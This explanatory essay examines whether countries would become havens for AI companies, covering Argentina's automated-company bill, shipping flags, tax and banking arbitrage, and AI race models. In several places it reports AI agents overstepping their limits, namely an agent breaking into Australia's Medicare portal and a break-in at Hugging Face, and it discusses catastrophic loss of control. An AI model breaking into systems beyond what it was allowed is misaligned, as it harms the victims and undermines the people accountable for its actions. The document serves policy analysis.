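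Milei's best argument is that legal personality gives an organisation its own assets, which can be used to compensate victims. He would rather have "a net worth against which I can establish claim" than no protection, and he concludes that the riskier AI companies are, the stronger the case for giving them legal personality. This is also the argument that best addresses the interests of people abroad, since Article 14 does not distinguish between Argentine and foreign victims.

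The argument has two weaknesses. First, "no protection at all" is the wrong comparison in most cases, because an agent without its own company still has someone who runs it, and that person or firm may have to pay for the damage. If the owner moves the agent into a separate company with 1 million in the bank, the victim may have less to claim against. Legal personality helps the victim only if it makes someone traceable who would otherwise have stayed hidden, or sets aside money that would otherwise have been out of reach. Second, Milei predicts that AI will make it easier to start a business and that companies will therefore be smaller. Smaller companies would generally have less money to pay victims.

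Harari closes with a comparison to the Dutch East India Company, and Milei mentions Harari's image of "Jayakarta in flames". In 1619 the company destroyed Jayakarta, on Java, and built its headquarters there. Milei replies that the comparison is inaccurate because the Dutch state had given the company powers to govern territory, use military force and sign treaties, which no Argentine company would have. He sees the state as the true cause of the abuse, and he argues that a company is subject to the law if its host country can dissolve it or seize its assets.

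Milei is right about the difference in powers. But of Harari's objections, this one most clearly concerns harm abroad, which the reply does not address. The company's investors and the government that chartered it were in the Netherlands, while the people whose town burned were in Java and had no say in Dutch law. The Dutch state could have restrained the company but had much to gain from leaving it alone. If the state was to blame, as Milei argues, that is a reason to ask what would make a host government use its powers for the benefit of foreigners. The communiqué does not discuss people harmed abroad.

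Legal status may also matter less than both men suppose. OpenAI was rich, well known and properly registered when its agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal. Australia still waited 83 days for the company's email, and nobody has faced legal consequences. A victim needs someone to detect the harm, trace it to its source and enforce a claim. An article of company law can help with the claim, but it does little for detection or tracing.

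Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, thinks a welcoming legal environment could give Argentina a "huge competitive advantage". He told CNA that the bill could help people trace AI agents by specifying a digital identity for agents to use when they deal with people and companies. That would help foreigners as much as Argentines if agents show their identity when they do something wrong, but an agent that breaks into a system may not.

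### The debate in the Senate

The Senate's committee on general legislation first discussed the bill with Sturzenegger on 23 June and did not return to it until August. La Nación's *Senado* reports that at the August hearing Ricardo Nissen, who twice headed the office that supervises companies in Buenos Aires, complained that the bill's main purpose was to let business owners escape responsibility. The head of Argentina's financial intelligence unit, Matías Alvarez, supported the bill. He argued that it would help the authorities monitor and trace companies, as the Financial Action Task Force demands. That body sets international standards against money laundering, so at least one official was already defending the bill partly by appealing to an international standard.

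At a later hearing, some lawyers praised the bill's flexibility, while others wanted the Senate to reject it or to add environmental and human rights duties for large companies. El Día Online's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* also reports that officials in La Pampa and La Rioja opposed the bill, fearing that the national government would take over provincial powers. On 20 August, the Senado de Corrientes, the senate of a third province, made the same complaint in its *Resolución Nº 14* and asked the province's national senators to revise or remove the articles that regulate how provincial registers operate.

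This dispute has some bearing on AI because Article 2 of the bill forbids the public registers to restrict anything the law allows. For example, a register could not make proof of insurance a condition of registering an automated company. A common minimum standard would let each province be stricter than the rest, but Article 2 limits how strict its register can be.

The critics in Minuto Uno's *Del código al daño real* come closer to the problem of harm abroad. They object that the bill doesn't require insurance, real-time audits or a record of how the AI reached each decision. They also warn that some of the new companies could move money across borders instantly and anonymously. But they worry that Argentina's own authorities would lose control over tax evasion, fraud and money laundering, and that its citizens would be the subjects of a legal experiment without a safety net. Insurance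 and audits would also protect foreigners, though that is not why the critics asked for them.

El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that in August, after weeks of objections, the government decided to amend the bill, mainly its rules on automated companies. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that the amended text would require each automated company to have people responsible for it. iProfesional reports that the original version even allowed boards made up of AI agents. That is hard to reconcile with Articles 88 and 92, which already require a human administrator. Adding another name to the register would therefore do little, and the important question about the amendment is how much the responsible person would have to pay, and in what circumstances.

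A rival bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, would combine automated companies with human responsibility, identification of the real owners and safeguards for third parties. It is titled *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*. The bill shows that people can support a new legal form without supporting weak liability.

At the start of October 2026, the government's bill was still before the Senate and its text could change. Argentina's case can therefore show what a government wants to offer and how its critics respond, but not yet what automated companies do.

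### Wyoming and the Marshall Islands

Before Argentina's plan, Wyoming in 2021 and the Marshall Islands in 2022 passed laws offering a legal home to organisations partly run by software, known as decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO keeps its rules as software on a blockchain, a record shared among many computers, and its members usually vote with digital tokens. Both laws let a DAO register as a limited liability company, so that its members are not personally liable for all its debts. Neither law was written mainly for AI agents, but a DAO that already leaves routine decisions to software could add an agent fairly easily.

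The Argentine bill also covers DAOs, with the added conditions that they have human administrators and that all their token holders are identified. Ricardo Mihura Estrada, a former president of Bitcoin Argentina, told CNA that this would be difficult for an industry built around anonymity. The office of the president's spokesperson replied that a DAO could stay anonymous but would not get the legal benefits. This gives some support to Milei's claim that legal personality brings activity under the law, since organisations that want the benefits have to reveal who they are, although those with the most to hide can stay outside it.

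The three places also differ in how much of the harm they would bear and in who could overrule them. Wyoming has fewer than 600,000 inhabitants, so nearly all the harm from a company registered there could fall on people elsewhere, but Congress and the federal courts can act on behalf of other Americans. The Marshall Islands have about 40,000 inhabitants, or roughly one in 200,000 people worldwide. No higher government can overrule the Marshall Islands or Argentina. A very small country could also be tempted by fees too small to make the business worthwhile for Argentina.

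For the same reason, one country's refusal can't do much to stop companies that run with no human in charge. If such companies are too dangerous to permit anywhere, a ban would have to be international, because founders could otherwise register in whichever country still allowed them. The Argentine bill requires a human administrator, but another country could drop that requirement.

### What Argentina would gain

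Some of the plan's gains would be new value that would not exist without the change in law. Maria Gisele Cano, a corporate lawyer in the province of Buenos Aires, told CNA that automated companies would have a clearer and more predictable framework. She had received more than a dozen enquiries from entrepreneurs in Argentina and abroad. If legal uncertainty is keeping some of them from starting useful businesses, removing it would benefit the world. Simpler paperwork would also save Argentine companies money. But Article 14 itself would probably create only modest new value, because a business that can already operate as an ordinary company gains little from being called an automated one. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, compares automated companies to supermarkets without cashiers, which already exist.

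Most of the tax revenue that Sturzenegger hopes for would come from activity diverted from other countries. If a company registers in Buenos Aires instead of Delaware, with the same customers and the same agents, Argentina gains revenue that another country loses. The gain would also shrink if other countries copied the law. Alejandro Rodríguez, a former member of Congress, asked whether Argentina would be the only country competing for these companies, and said the plan could multiply GDP by six without creating a single job.

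His remark about jobs points to Ireland, the best-known example of a country that has grown rich partly by hosting foreign companies. Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, but much of the increase existed only on paper, because multinational companies had moved intellectual property and other assets to their Irish subsidiaries. The growth was so misleading that Ireland's statistics office developed another measure of national income that removes most of this effect.

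Something similar could happen on a larger scale with automated companies. Suppose a foreign-owned company reports profits of 100 in Argentina, pays 25 in tax and sends the other 75 to its owners. Argentina's GDP rises by 100, but Argentines keep only 25. An ordinary factory would also pay wages and buy from local suppliers. An automated company that rents servers in Norway would do very little of either, so the tax would be almost the whole gain. A government that wanted to attract more of these companies would be under pressure to reduce that tax.

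Ireland got more than paper profits, since foreign companies employ many people there and pay a large part of the country's corporation tax. But Ireland also offered them access to the European single market and an English-speaking workforce, which Argentina can't copy with a company law. Data centres would bring Argentina more tangible benefits. In October 2025, months before the bill, OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy announced plans for one with an investment of up to $25 billion. Milei promotes Patagonia's cold weather and energy supply as advantages for such projects. Where those conditions do make computing cheaper, the saving is new value.

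Argentina's home share of harm would be very small. Sturzenegger expects the agents to produce for the whole world. Argentina has 50 million people, about 0.6% of the world's population, so it would bear about 0.6% of the expected harm if harm were spread evenly across people. The true share could be higher, because new companies often start with local customers and criminals may find local victims first. Argentina would also suffer if a few bad companies made foreign banks and customers distrust all Argentine companies. But even at several times 0.6%, the home share would be far below the level at which a country in the ten-country example had reason to keep the floor.

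The bill does not necessarily fail the world's test, because only the additional harm counts, and an agent that moves its registration from Delaware to Buenos Aires may behave as it did before. The bill's limits on liability are close to those that other countries already offer, so the present text may add little harm. It would add more if Argentina shielded the companies from foreign investigators, or if the new form encouraged owners to separate risky agents from the money that could pay for the damage. According to iProfesional, the computer scientists in Buenos Aires warn of a similar danger, that people too far removed from the consequences of automated decisions could have an incentive to cut back on supervision.

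Argentina might keep little of the gain, which is a good reason for Argentines to doubt the plan, but that doesn't remove the conflict with other countries' interests. Suppose the plan brought in only 10 in tax while adding 500 of expected harm around the world. At a home share of 0.6%, Argentina would bear 3 of that harm and still come out 7 ahead, while the rest of the world would bear 497.

It is uncertain whether companies would come. Lan Xuezhao, a managing partner at the investment firm Basis Set Ventures, told CNA that founders of AI companies worry most about the cost and supply of computing power, chips and energy. She thinks light rules could become more attractive as American and European regulators become stricter, but she doubts that the bill alone would make Argentina a centre for AI. She thinks it matters more whether talented people move there.

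## Do lighter rules attract business? Evidence from shipping, tax, banking and pollution

Argentina's company law is still a bill, so nobody can yet test whether it would attract AI companies. Older industries offer better evidence because their businesses have had decades to respond to differences between countries' rules. Shipowners have changed flags and multinational companies have moved profits on a very large scale. Banks and manufacturers have also responded to lighter rules, but much less.

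### Ships' flags and company profits

A merchant ship must fly a country's flag, and that country's laws on safety, labour and pollution apply on board. International law requires a "genuine link" between the ship and the country, such as an owner who lives there. Countries with open registries, or flags of convenience, accept foreign-owned ships for a fee without any such link.

According to *Maritime and other transport* (2026), from the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the three largest ship registers. Together they account for about 45% of the carrying capacity of the world's fleet, and the Marshall Islands alone accounts for roughly an eighth. The biggest owners, however, are in Greece, China and Japan. The Greek newspaper To Vima reports that only 562 of 5,124 Greek-owned ships flew the Greek flag in January 2025.

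*Evading Corporate Responsibilities* (Vuillemey 2020) examines why shipowners change flags, using monthly records of the flag and owner of 1,715 large merchant ships from the year they were built until they were scrapped or sank. Among container ships worldwide, the share of tonnage under flags of convenience rose from 19.6% in 1980 to 82.3% in 2019. Existing owners were switching flags, because the rise still appears when each ship and each owner is compared only with its own past, which rules out new owners with different habits as the whole explanation. Owners switched more often when freight rates were low. A company that had just lost a ship at sea, which is mostly bad luck and hurts its finances, was more likely to change the flags of its other ships within three months.

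These results are good evidence that owners change flags to save money, but they don't show which cost the owners want to avoid. Open registries offer low taxes and secrecy as well as lax enforcement of safety rules, and a company short of cash would welcome all three. The way owners divide up their companies is better evidence about liability. In 2020 about 90% of the world's registered shipowners were subsidiaries with a single ship, so the victims of an oil spill may have only one ship to claim against. Vuillemey also found that when port inspectors detained a ship as unsafe, its owner was more likely to move it into a new subsidiary within three months. The owner of a risky AI agent could similarly move it into an Argentine automated company.

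Experts disagree about how much safety has suffered. Vuillemey concludes that flags of convenience have made the world's ships older and more likely to be lost at sea. *From Flags of Convenience to Flags of Deceit* (2025), an article on the law of the sea, argues that worries about open registries' control over distant ships have largely subsided. It considers the "shadow fleet", the ageing tankers that carry oil in breach of sanctions, a greater concern. Pressure from inspectors in foreign ports may explain part of the improvement.

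Panama's record is mixed too. Lloyd's List, a shipping journal, reports that European and North Atlantic inspectors keep Panama on their middle "grey" list, while Asian and Pacific inspectors put it on the better "white" list. Panama has recently removed shadow-fleet ships from its register and introduced age limits, and its fleet shrank by only 1.9%. Malta must follow European Union shipping rules, yet *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, by the German shipping institute ISL, lists it with Liberia among the fast-growing registers. So a register can be somewhat stricter than its rivals and still keep its customers.

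A company can move its profits to another country even more easily than a shipowner can change a ship's flag. It can sell a patent to its own subsidiary in a low-tax country and then pay the subsidiary to use it. The profit appears in the low-tax country, although the staff and customers stay where they were.

*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) measured profit shifting by comparing profits with wages. Local firms in tax havens typically make 30 to 40 cents of profit before tax for every dollar they pay in wages, while foreign-owned firms in Ireland report $8 for every dollar of wages. Some of this gap could be genuine, since foreign firms may use more machinery or do more research, but differences in machinery and other capital explain at most a tenth of it. Multinationals moved an estimated 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens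 in 2015, and American companies moved more than half of theirs. A separate method, based on payments for services and interest flowing into the havens, gave a similar total.

The estimate measures how much profit companies have moved, but not how much more would move if a country cut its tax rate by one percentage point. It also concerns tax, which a company can calculate exactly, and the cost of a safety rule is often harder to predict. But the study supports two parts of the argument about hosting. Havens profit, because they collect more corporate tax relative to their national income than countries with higher rates do. Other governments have also reacted. The average corporate tax rate fell from 49% in 1985 to 24% in 2018, partly because countries were competing for profits and investment. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax to limit this competition.

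### Bank lending and factories

Banks depend on courts, borrowers and local staff, so they consider more than how light the rules are. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, compared surveys of bank regulation with the loans and investments that banks from 26 countries held in 120 countries between 1996 and 2007. These holdings grew by an average of 2.9% a year. Other things being equal, growth was 2.25 percentage points higher in the country with the fewest restrictions on what banks may do than in the country with the most. Banks from countries with stricter rules also tended to increase their lending abroad faster. In separate data on 301 large banks, those from heavily regulated countries were more likely to open subsidiaries in countries with lighter rules.

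The direction of cause is less certain, since a government might relax its rules because foreign money is arriving, or tighten them because it is leaving. To address this, Houston and his colleagues predicted each country's regulation from characteristics such as its latitude, ethnic diversity and years of independence. They still found the same result, but their method assumes that these characteristics affect bank lending only through regulation and the other factors in the analysis, which is debatable. The study also measured only where banks lent, so it does not show whether the loans were reckless.

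Its most useful finding for Argentina is that light regulation attracted far more lending to countries with strong protection for property and creditors than to countries without it. Argentina has defaulted on its government debt nine times, so AI companies might hesitate to keep valuable assets there even if they like its company law.

Lending can move towards lighter rules even when governments aren't competing to loosen them. *Competition among regulators and credit market integration* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006) uses a mathematical model to explain when they would compete. In the model, each regulator cares about its own banks' profits and stability. If it lets its banks hold less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, they can lend more cheaply and take business from foreign rivals. Part of the added risk falls on other countries, so every regulator sets its standard too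 low. A joint regulator would take the whole risk into account, but might have to impose the same standard on very different countries. The model therefore predicts joint regulation mainly among similar countries.

Governments' behaviour only partly fits the model. According to the surveys that Houston and his colleagues used, most countries tightened their restrictions on banks between 1999 and 2006, even as money flowed to countries with lighter rules. CFA Institute (2020), a professional body for investment managers, notes that Switzerland raised its capital standards and its share of the European market grew, while less regulated German banks lost ground. Two countries are too few to establish the cause, but customers may well prefer a bank that is less likely to fail. However, the European Central Bank and the Bank of England have recently delayed the latest international capital rules.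 According to Money and Banking's *Basel Endgame*, a July 2025 commentary, they cited American inaction as a reason.

Companies may also avoid rules that did little good. *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions* (Karolyi and Taboada, 2015) examined 916 deals in which a bank bought a majority stake in a foreign bank. The buyers tended to come from countries with stricter regulation than their targets. Karolyi later wrote in a summary that some forms of this behaviour may not be a cause for concern.

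Factories are harder to move than loans, and economists struggled for years to find any effect of pollution rules on them. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) showed why simply comparing imports from countries with lax and strict rules is misleading. The United States imported relatively clean goods from Mexico, where rules were presumably lax, and dirtier goods from Canada, where they were stricter. Mexico's advantage was probably cheap labour and Canada's was probably natural resources, and these advantages hid the effect of regulation.

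Levinson and Taylor therefore followed about 130 American industries from 1977 to 1986 to see how trade changed when an industry's own pollution-control costs rose. When those costs, as a share of the value the industry produced, went up by 1%, net imports rose by about 0.2% from Mexico and 0.4% from Canada. But measured costs can understate how strict the rules are, because an industry spends a smaller share on pollution control once its dirtiest production has moved abroad. When Levinson and Taylor corrected for this by predicting each industry's costs from the states in which it was concentrated, the estimates rose to 0.4% for Mexico and 0.6% for Canada. For the average industry, stricter rules added $14 million to net imports from Mexico and $79 million to those from Canada, while total trade with the two countries grew by $154 million and $601 million. They put the effect at about 10%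 of the growth in trade.

The corrected estimates are less secure than the simpler ones because the method failed one standard statistical check, which tests whether the location of industries affects trade other than through pollution costs. Trade figures also can't show whether a factory closed in Ohio and reopened in Mexico. *Pollution Havens* (2022) notes that such studies leave out how and where American policy changes foreign production or pollution.

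The effect is modest partly because pollution control is cheap for most industries. It cost the average industry in Levinson and Taylor's data 1.2% of the value it produced. When Ederington and Levinson investigated why the effect was so hard to detect, they found that the industries with the highest costs also have the most trouble moving. A metal smelter, for example, needs ore, a port and a great deal of power, so it can't easily move. After accounting for mobility, they found a significant effect on imports in polluting industries that can relocate more easily.

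### Which of these an AI agent resembles

Some parts of an AI agent's business can move to another country as easily as a ship can change its flag, but others are as hard to move as a smelter.

| Part of the business | Time needed to move it | What holds it in place | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company registration | Days to months | Shareholders, trust in the courts, access to banks | Ship's flag |
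| Profits | As long as it takes to transfer the rights to the software | Tax rules | Multinationals' profits |
| The running agent and its records | Often hours or days | Spare capacity elsewhere, data laws, distance from users | Bank lending |
| Data centre | Years to build another one | Power, chips, export licences, money already spent | Factory |
| Research staff | Months to years | Families, visas, colleagues, other employers nearby | None of the four |

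Recent moves within the United States show how quickly a company can change its legal home. In January 2024 a judge in Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, cancelled Elon Musk's pay package at the carmaker Tesla. His rocket company SpaceX moved its registration to Texas about two weeks later, and Tesla's shareholders approved the same move in June. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice*, an opinion piece, adds that Dropbox and the investment firm Pershing Square chose Nevada. Delaware has reason to worry, since it gets about a third of its revenue from taxes on the companies registered there. But these companies were unhappy with Delaware's company law and courts, so their moves are not evidence that an AI company would leave over AI safety rules.

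Companies tend to stay where their staff are, even when they are registered elsewhere. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured its business as a Delaware company and promised California's attorney general that it would remain in California, where most of its researchers worked. Inference Magazine expects this tie to weaken as AI agents do more of the work, because a growing share of a company's labour could then move between data centres. That forecast is about companies with few employees, and the companies that build the most advanced models still compete fiercely for people.

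Computing capacity is concentrated in a few countries. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their database of large AI systems and China about 15%. The database covers only 10% to 20% of the world's total, so the exact shares are uncertain. The United States had no general federal law on AI safety, but it also has the largest AI companies, abundant capital and the designers of the leading chips. The figures can't separate the effect of light rules from these other advantages.

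The location of the next data centre often depends on electricity supply. According to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025), a data centre can be running in two to three years, but new transmission lines in advanced economies take four to eight. Ireland could take in almost unlimited paper profits, but its grid limits how many data centres it can host. By 2024 data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity, according to Ireland's statistics office, and the grid operator had effectively stopped accepting new ones around Dublin.

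A simple calculation suggests why access to electricity can matter more than rules. Suppose, with invented figures, that a data centre would earn its owner 5 billion a year and that a safeguard would cost 100 million a year, or 1 billion over ten years. If a country without the safeguard kept the owner waiting three months longer for electricity, the owner would lose 1.25 billion in earnings and do better in the stricter country. But a rule that delayed construction by a year would cost the owner 5 billion, far more than the wait for electricity.

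Access to chips is a further constraint, which the host country may not control. The United Arab Emirates can set up a low-tax business zone on its own, but it needs US permission to import the most advanced American chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. A country that wants to attract data centres with very light rules may therefore have to accept stricter ones to get the chips.

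Still, a data centre's customers can move abroad even though the building can't. If Norway required every data centre to keep detailed logs of what agents do, a company renting servers there could move its agent to another country within days, provided it found spare capacity. The Norwegian owner would lose a customer. When demand for chips exceeds supply, another customer would soon take the space, so the rule would cost Norway little. If the world later had more chips than it needed, owners would have to compete for customers and would press their governments for lighter rules.

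The profits can also leave a country where the servers stay. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an economy in which robots remain where companies install them, while a foreign owner collects much of the income from AI as a licence fee. The model assumes this fee, so it can't prove that the income will go abroad. But the assumption is reasonable for a country that hosts another country's AI company, and it means that even a large data centre may add less to the host's tax revenue than its size suggests.

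### Competition can also raise standards

The evidence so far has been about businesses that move to escape rules, but moving may not help them if the rules apply wherever they want to sell. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. The California market was too large for carmakers to give up, so they built cars that met the limits. Other states gained the right to adopt California's standards, and in 1990 Congress brought the national limits up to California's level. Vogel called this the California effect. Once manufacturers have paid to meet a strict standard, they have less reason to oppose it elsewhere, and may even want their competitors to have to meet it too.

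The legal scholar Anu Bradford found a similar pattern in the European Union's influence on foreign companies. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020) she sets out five conditions for it. The market must be large, and its government must want strict rules and be able to enforce them. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, and companies must find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to make different versions for different markets.

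The last two conditions determine how far the effect can help with AI agents. A company can move its registration but not Europe's consumers, so rules on what it sells to them are much harder to escape than rules that depend on where it is registered. The EU's AI Act relies partly on this. People outside Europe also benefit if the safeguard is part of the model itself, because training a second, less careful model would be expensive. They benefit much less if the company can switch the safeguard on for each customer. For example, it could keep full logs for its European customers and none for the rest, at almost no extra cost.

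The effect also depends on companies wanting to sell in the place with the stricter rules. Carmakers had to meet California's limits because they wanted to sell cars there. But the company whose agent damages a hospital's records in Portugal may have no customers in Europe, and then it loses no sales by ignoring European standards. A hacker, or a careless company that serves only customers in Asia, can also harm Europeans without selling them anything.

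Some writers welcome the idea of a haven. Human Progress' essay *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI*, first published in July 2025, praises "flags of convenience" for AI and recommends Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador. It argues that governments would make better rules if companies could leave, just as a McDonald's serves its customers better because there is a Burger King across the street. The essay warns that the United States registered half of the world's shipping capacity in the 1950s and registers 0.57% today. That decline was real, but the early share was partly a temporary result of the Second World War, when American shipyards built thousands of cargo ships.

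The best point in the essay's favour is that governments make needless rules, and a company's threat to leave may be the quickest way to remove them. A small AI company can't lobby Washington as effectively as OpenAI can, but it can register in Estonia online. Two of the essay's four examples also suggest that havens don't have to be lax. Strong legal protection and good infrastructure attract companies to Singapore, as do low taxes, and Estonia applies EU law. This fits the finding of Houston and his colleagues that light rules work best with good institutions.

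The restaurant comparison has the same weakness as Tiebout's account of towns, because the people an agent harms abroad can't take their business elsewhere. The essay and the critics of havens do agree that companies will move.

### How strong the premise is

The premise that activity moves towards lighter rules is strong for legal homes. Changing registration is cheap, and shipowners and multinationals have shown that companies will separate their legal home from their real business when it pays. The main doubts are whether founders will trust the courts of a country with lighter rules, and whether banks and customers will deal with companies registered there. No study has yet measured how AI companies respond to differences in AI rules.

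A haven could also do harm without attracting many companies. If AI companies behave like the owners of detained ships, many of those that register in a haven will expect to need protection from the people they harm.

The premise that lighter rules attract business is much weaker for computing capacity. Existing data centres stay where they are, and companies choose sites for new ones largely by the supply of power and chips. Lighter rules may determine the choice between two otherwise equally good sites, and they matter more if strict rules would cause long delays. Customers who rent servers can leave sooner, but only if there is spare capacity elsewhere.

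This difference changes the result of the ten-country example, in which a country gained from adopting the common floor alone only if its home share of harm was above about 17%. If no business left, that threshold would fall to 1 ÷ 18, or about 6%. A large country with most of its AI business in data centres may therefore have good reason to be careful even if no other country joins it, though a small country that sells registrations has much less reason to do so.

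## How hosting differs from a race between leading AI powers

The United States and China are large enough to have their own reasons for careful rules, but they are also competing to build the most capable AI, and each fears what would happen if the other won. This race differs from the competition to host AI agents in who gets hurt. Most of the harm done by an AI haven's agents falls on other countries, while a country that loses control of the world's most powerful AI will probably be among the victims. People often treat the two as a single problem because safety can suffer in both.

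A global catastrophe would cause enormous total harm without changing each country's home share of it. Argentina would bear only about 0.6% of the harm from a disaster that killed everyone, but every Argentine would die. A small home share therefore makes a government careless only about limited harm. A government that believes its own AI could cause a global disaster has a selfish reason to be careful, though the fear of losing the race may outweigh it.

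### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

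Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, even their own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level x by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth ex to it. The cost is a higher risk of disaster, but the team's own carelessness makes that difference only if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when

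x = μ ÷ (en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With more teams in the race, each is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do.

What the teams know about each other also matters. The figures below come from the paper's formulas with e = 1 and μ = 2, so skill can make twice as much difference to the score as dropping every precaution.

| What teams know about skill | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
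|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own level only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's level | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because it shows a leader how close its nearest rival is. When all teams know everything and e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3. Teams that know nothing can't adjust their risks to the size of their lead.

Adding teams sometimes makes the race safer. If each team knows only its own skill, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With enmity e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model. Among five teams that don't know any team's skill, including their own, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

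The model leaves out the main benefit of inspections, which is to show that a rival is keeping a promise to hold back, because no team in the model can make such a promise. This omission limits what can be drawn from the result about information, which seems to count against inspections because inspectors would learn how far each side had got.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) found that a race doesn't always need regulation. In its model, teams that ignore safety work faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. If the race is short and careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, teams choose to be careless when the probability of a setback is between about 33% and 78%, even though they would be better off if all were careful. Above that range, the danger is enough to make teams careful without regulation. Below it, speed is worth the risk and safety rules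 do more harm than good.

### Four possible worlds

In the model of Armstrong and his colleagues, a team loses no more from a disaster than it would gain from a successful AI. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow the loss to be larger and ask when a government would stop for selfish reasons. They study artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in virtually all economically relevant areas. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe.

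The model has two states, a leader and a laggard, and each either races or pauses temporarily to make the technology as safe as possible. One state always wins. If the winner raced, there is a 15% probability of a catastrophe that harms each state by C, but there is no such risk if the winner paused. Without a catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W = 1.

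The capability gap, Δ, determines who is likely to win. If both states make the same choice, the leader's probability of winning is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where σ stands for technological uncertainty. The larger σ is, the less the gap decides. A state that races while its rival pauses gets the equivalent of 0.15 in extra capability. If σ is 0.1 and the two states are equal, this raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

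Suppose two equal states with W = 1 both think a catastrophe would be three times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 to a state and racing only 0.33, so the state pauses. If the rival races, pausing is worth −0.19 and racing −0.03, so the state races. Each state therefore has two thresholds for C. Above the lower one, it pauses if its rival does, and above the higher one, it pauses whatever its rival does. Combining both states' thresholds gives four "worlds". The ranges below follow from the paper's formulas for W = 1 and σ = 0.1, and the clear leader is a state that would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

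| World | What happens | C if the states are equal | C if one is a clear leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

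In Safe Harmony, nobody needs a treaty. In Trust, a state has no wish to cheat if it is confident its rival has paused, so the two need a way to reassure each other but no penalties. Preemption is much harder because it includes cases where, as in the ten-country example, each side gains by breaking a mutually beneficial agreement, so an agreement would need enforcement.

### Whether governments share the same fear

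The model's most doubtful assumption is that both governments agree on the probability and the cost. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that differing beliefs could change the result. The 15% is their own judgement, based on surveys. Typical forecasts in those surveys are nearer 5% for human extinction and higher for other catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of control.

A small change to the example shows how much disagreement matters. Suppose that two equal rivals both put the cost of a catastrophe at 5, but one thinks its probability is 15% and the other 5%. Racing makes them as fast as before. Under the model's payoffs, a state joins a pausing rival only if

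probability × (1 + C) ≥ 0.39.

For the worried state this comes to 0.15 × 6 = 0.9, so it would join a pause. For the calm state it comes to 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, so it races whatever its rival does, and the worried state then does better by racing too. If both accepted the 15% figure, they could keep up a pause without penalties, but if an argument convinces only one of them, both still race.

The model also assumes that a pause removes all the risk, however long it lasts. If researchers used the time badly, or needed ten years and got one, pausing would be worth less than the model implies. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but their formulas include no outcome in which nobody builds it.

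The size of the winner's advantage, W, is also uncertain. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, the two thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts that a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination, since energy, manufacturing and alliances also matter. If he is right, both governments have less to fear from a pause than they think.

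Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, and cite opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that followed. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. But official concern can fall as well as rise, and none of this evidence measures what China's leaders believe.

### What companies and governments said in 2026

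Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in September that AI companies must improve their models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). One reason he gave was that AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was that the break-in at Hugging Face convinced him that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. His essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from AI company employees.

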